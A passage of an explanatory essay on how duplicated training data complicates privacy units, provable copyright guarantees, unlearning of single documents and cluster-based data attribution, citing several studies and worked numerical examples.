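Another option is to protect everything one person wrote instead of a single document. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that this is still not enough, because private information often appears in text written by other people. If forty friends mention someone's illness, withholding one friend's messages leaves those of the other thirty-nine. The illness also doesn't become less private because more people know about it. The right unit would be every text that reveals the illness, however it is worded, but according to the paper, the boundaries of a secret in language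 are very hard, perhaps impossible, to define.

### Copyright and the model that never saw the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a guarantee called near access-freeness. It compares the developer's model, p, with a "safe" model that never had access to a copyrighted work C. In its strictest version, the following must hold for every work C, prompt x and output y:

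> p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

If the safe model has a 1 in 2^100 chance of reproducing a passage and k is 10, the developer's model has at most a 1 in 2^90 chance. But if the developer makes the "safe" model by deleting one of forty copies, that model might still reproduce the passage half the time. With k = 1, the developer's model could then reproduce it every time and still pass the test.

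The definition itself avoids this mistake because it requires the safe model to have no access to the work. Vyas and colleagues suggest clustering the data by content or authorship so that related works can be left out together.

Copies also matter for their practical method. Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too long, so they split the data into two halves, train a model on each, and build a combined model that gives an output a high probability only if both models do. If a work appears only once, one of the two models has never trained on it. But if copies land in both halves, both models may memorize the work, and the combined model can still reproduce it.

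One proposal for works with up to m copies is to split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part has no copy. Forty copies would require 41 parts, each with about 2.4% of the data. If the developer can find all forty copies and put them in the same part, two parts are enough.

Vyas and colleagues used the second approach in an experiment with images. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, until the copies made up about 2% of the training data. They then split the data into two halves, each containing all the copies of one picture. A model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, while a model trained on one half reproduced only the picture in that half. The researchers then rejected any image from the full model that had a far higher probability under that model than under at least one of the half models. None of 2,000 accepted images reproduced either picture.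 The method worked here because the researchers had added the copies themselves and knew where they all were.

### Golden datasets

Near access-freeness has weaknesses even without duplicates. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can meet this standard and still let a user reconstruct the training data through many prompts, because each answer can leak a little of it.

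Cohen proposes a guarantee for users who don't try to copy. In a hypothetical "clean room", a user works with a model trained without a certain work or anything derived from it. Cohen calls the user β-blameless if the chance that they produce something substantially similar to that work is at most β. The guarantee limits the chance that a β-blameless user copies any work when using the real model.

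It requires differentially private training and a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. The chance of copying is then at most:

> (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

N is the number of copyrighted works that something in the dataset derives from. With ε = 1, N = 10,000, β = one in a billion and δ = 0, the limit is about 1 in 37,000.

The proof needs the golden condition because differential privacy covers the removal of one example. In a golden dataset, removing everything derived from a work removes at most one item. If m items derive from a work, its factor e^ε becomes e^(mε). In the example above, a work with ten copies would add 0.00002 to the limit, nearly as much as all the other works together. A work with twenty copies would add 0.49, and with twenty-one the limit would exceed 1. The guarantee would still hold for works that meet the condition.

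A golden dataset differs from a deduplicated one. In Cohen's example, the dataset may contain the cover of the Beatles album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright. Copyright also doesn't protect facts, so the dataset could keep two reporters' independent stories about the Maren Holt, even though they are substitutes when the target is the name of the town. A similarity search could therefore miss a parody that matters for copyright and flag two stories that are both allowed.

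Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to pretrain a foundation model is hopeless.

The redundancy null may also not help in a copyright dispute. Cohen cites an objection that Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann make to near access-freeness, that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse reproducing one newspaper's article by pointing to thirty-nine other copies. Cohen suggests a policy under which the model's provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Expert witnesses would then have to assess the size of the cluster.

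### Unlearning one document

The editor might ask the developer to remove the newspaper's page from a model already trained on it. Retraining without the page fully satisfies that request, but the retrained model may still reproduce the article.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested this with image classifiers. They trained models on chosen target images, with or without altered versions of those images in the training data. They then deleted only the targets, retrained from scratch, and tried to reconstruct the targets from the new models. The reconstructions usually still resembled the targets if the training data included altered versions, but not otherwise. The method may have been reconstructing one of the remaining versions, but even then, deleting only the target would do little for someone who wanted the picture gone.

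The language model experiments used eight approximate unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model, because retraining would have taken too much compute. Each target was a question and answer, and some models were also trained on paraphrases of it. After unlearning the target, those models usually reproduced its answer more closely than models trained without the paraphrases.

Redundancy can't explain all of these failures, because the unlearning methods also failed without it. When Xu and colleagues trained models on the targets alone and then unlearned those targets, the models still answered paraphrased questions better than they had before training. No other version of the answer was in the fine-tuning data, so the unlearning itself must have been incomplete.

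Paraphrases can even make unlearning easier. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on several descriptions of each fact were better at forgetting chosen facts while keeping unrelated ones. This result probably differs from that of Xu and colleagues because the goal was to remove a fact, while they tried to remove one text and left its paraphrases alone.

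Xu and colleagues argue that unlearning should remove everything the model learned from a target, including what it also learned from similar examples. For images, they suggest deleting the most similar examples along with the target before retraining. That makes sense for a private phone number but less sense for the editor's request, because the other thirty-nine newspapers may want their pages to stay. A developer should ask whether a request concerns a document or its content, and shouldn't promise to remove the content if they will delete only the document.

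Duplicates are also a security problem. *Data Duplication* (2025) considers attackers who exploit duplicates in unlearning, including near-duplicates designed to get past deduplication. An attacker could submit the same data twice in different forms and ask for only one to be removed.

### Objections to using clusters

The most serious problem is that someone has to decide where a cluster ends, and that decision can determine the result. When Liu and colleagues deleted memorized passages and retrained, the model could still complete 40% or 1% of them, depending on how loosely a match was defined. They doubt that a better similarity measure would solve this, because a model can learn a passage from small pieces even when the training set contains no long part of it.

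Reporting results at several thresholds helps. If a narrow and a broad cluster have about the same effect, the exact boundary hardly matters. If the effects differ, the looser matches may contribute to the target, or deleting the broad cluster may have removed other useful text. We can't determine from the results alone which cluster is right.

Clusters can also be too small. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) divided a collection of face photographs into 12 clusters. With many more, the clusters would have been too alike to say clearly which one mattered most. The ranking of the clusters also changed between training runs with different random seeds, so using clusters doesn't remove the need for repeated runs.

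Large clusters may also look important partly because they are large. In the ridge model, deleting a cluster of forty copies lowers the weight by 0.976, while deleting a unique page about another ship lowers that ship's weight by 0.5. Dividing by the number of pages reverses the ranking, since the cluster's effect is then 0.024 per page and the unique page's is still 0.5. The total is more useful for predicting the effect of a deletion, and the average is more useful for deciding which pages are worth the computation.

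To separate the effect of the report's content from the effect of its repetition, the developer also needs to delete all copies but one, because an equal-sized control deletion doesn't distinguish the two.

Pages in the same cluster may differ in ways that matter for another target. One newspaper might add a sentence about where the captain was born. Deleting that page would barely affect the model's answer about the accident but could remove its answer about the captain's birthplace. Reporting single-page and cluster effects together can reveal this difference. However, the developer has to think of asking about the captain, and measuring single-page effects can take thousands of training runs.

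Finally, a cluster's effect doesn't determine how much credit each publisher should get. The developer can divide the credit by a stated rule, and each publisher's share depends on that rule. With equal shares, each of the forty pages gets 0.024. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proposes a rule that gives the original creators the full value of their data and gives copiers only what the copies add. Under this rule, if one of the forty pages were the original, it would get 0.5 and each of the others about 0.012.

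That seems fairer, but it requires knowing which page came first. In the ship example, the agency wrote the report, but only the newspapers' pages are in the corpus. The rule would treat one of the newspapers as the creator and give the agency nothing. Experiments on the model can't correct this, because identical texts have the same effect no matter who wrote them.

### A comparison nobody seems to have made

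Outside toy problems, no published study seems to compare duplicate clusters with single examples as units of attribution on the same model. Ley and colleagues came closest by comparing group and single-example attribution, but their groups contained similar examples, not copies.

The indirect evidence comes from experiments that each measured only one side of the comparison between a single copy and a whole cluster. Meeus and colleagues found that near-copies lowered a record's self-influence even as the model's answers improved, but they did not report the effect of removing a whole set. Liu and colleagues removed all exact copies of many passages, but not single copies. Wei and colleagues had models with none of the planted copies, but no models with one copy fewer. Together, these results strongly suggest that single-example scores can be small for text that a model has learned well,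 but we can't tell from them how much larger the cluster's effect is.

The 1,000 models that Meeus and colleagues trained could probably be used to compare the effect of a whole cluster with the effect of one record, without any new training. Each of the five versions in a set had an independent 50% chance of inclusion, so for each set about 31 models should have trained on all five, about 31 on none, and about 31 on every version except the original. The difference in average loss on the original between the first and second groups would give the effect of the whole cluster, and the difference between the first and third would give the effect of one record. Thirty-one models per group is not many, but averaging over the 100 sets would reduce the noise.
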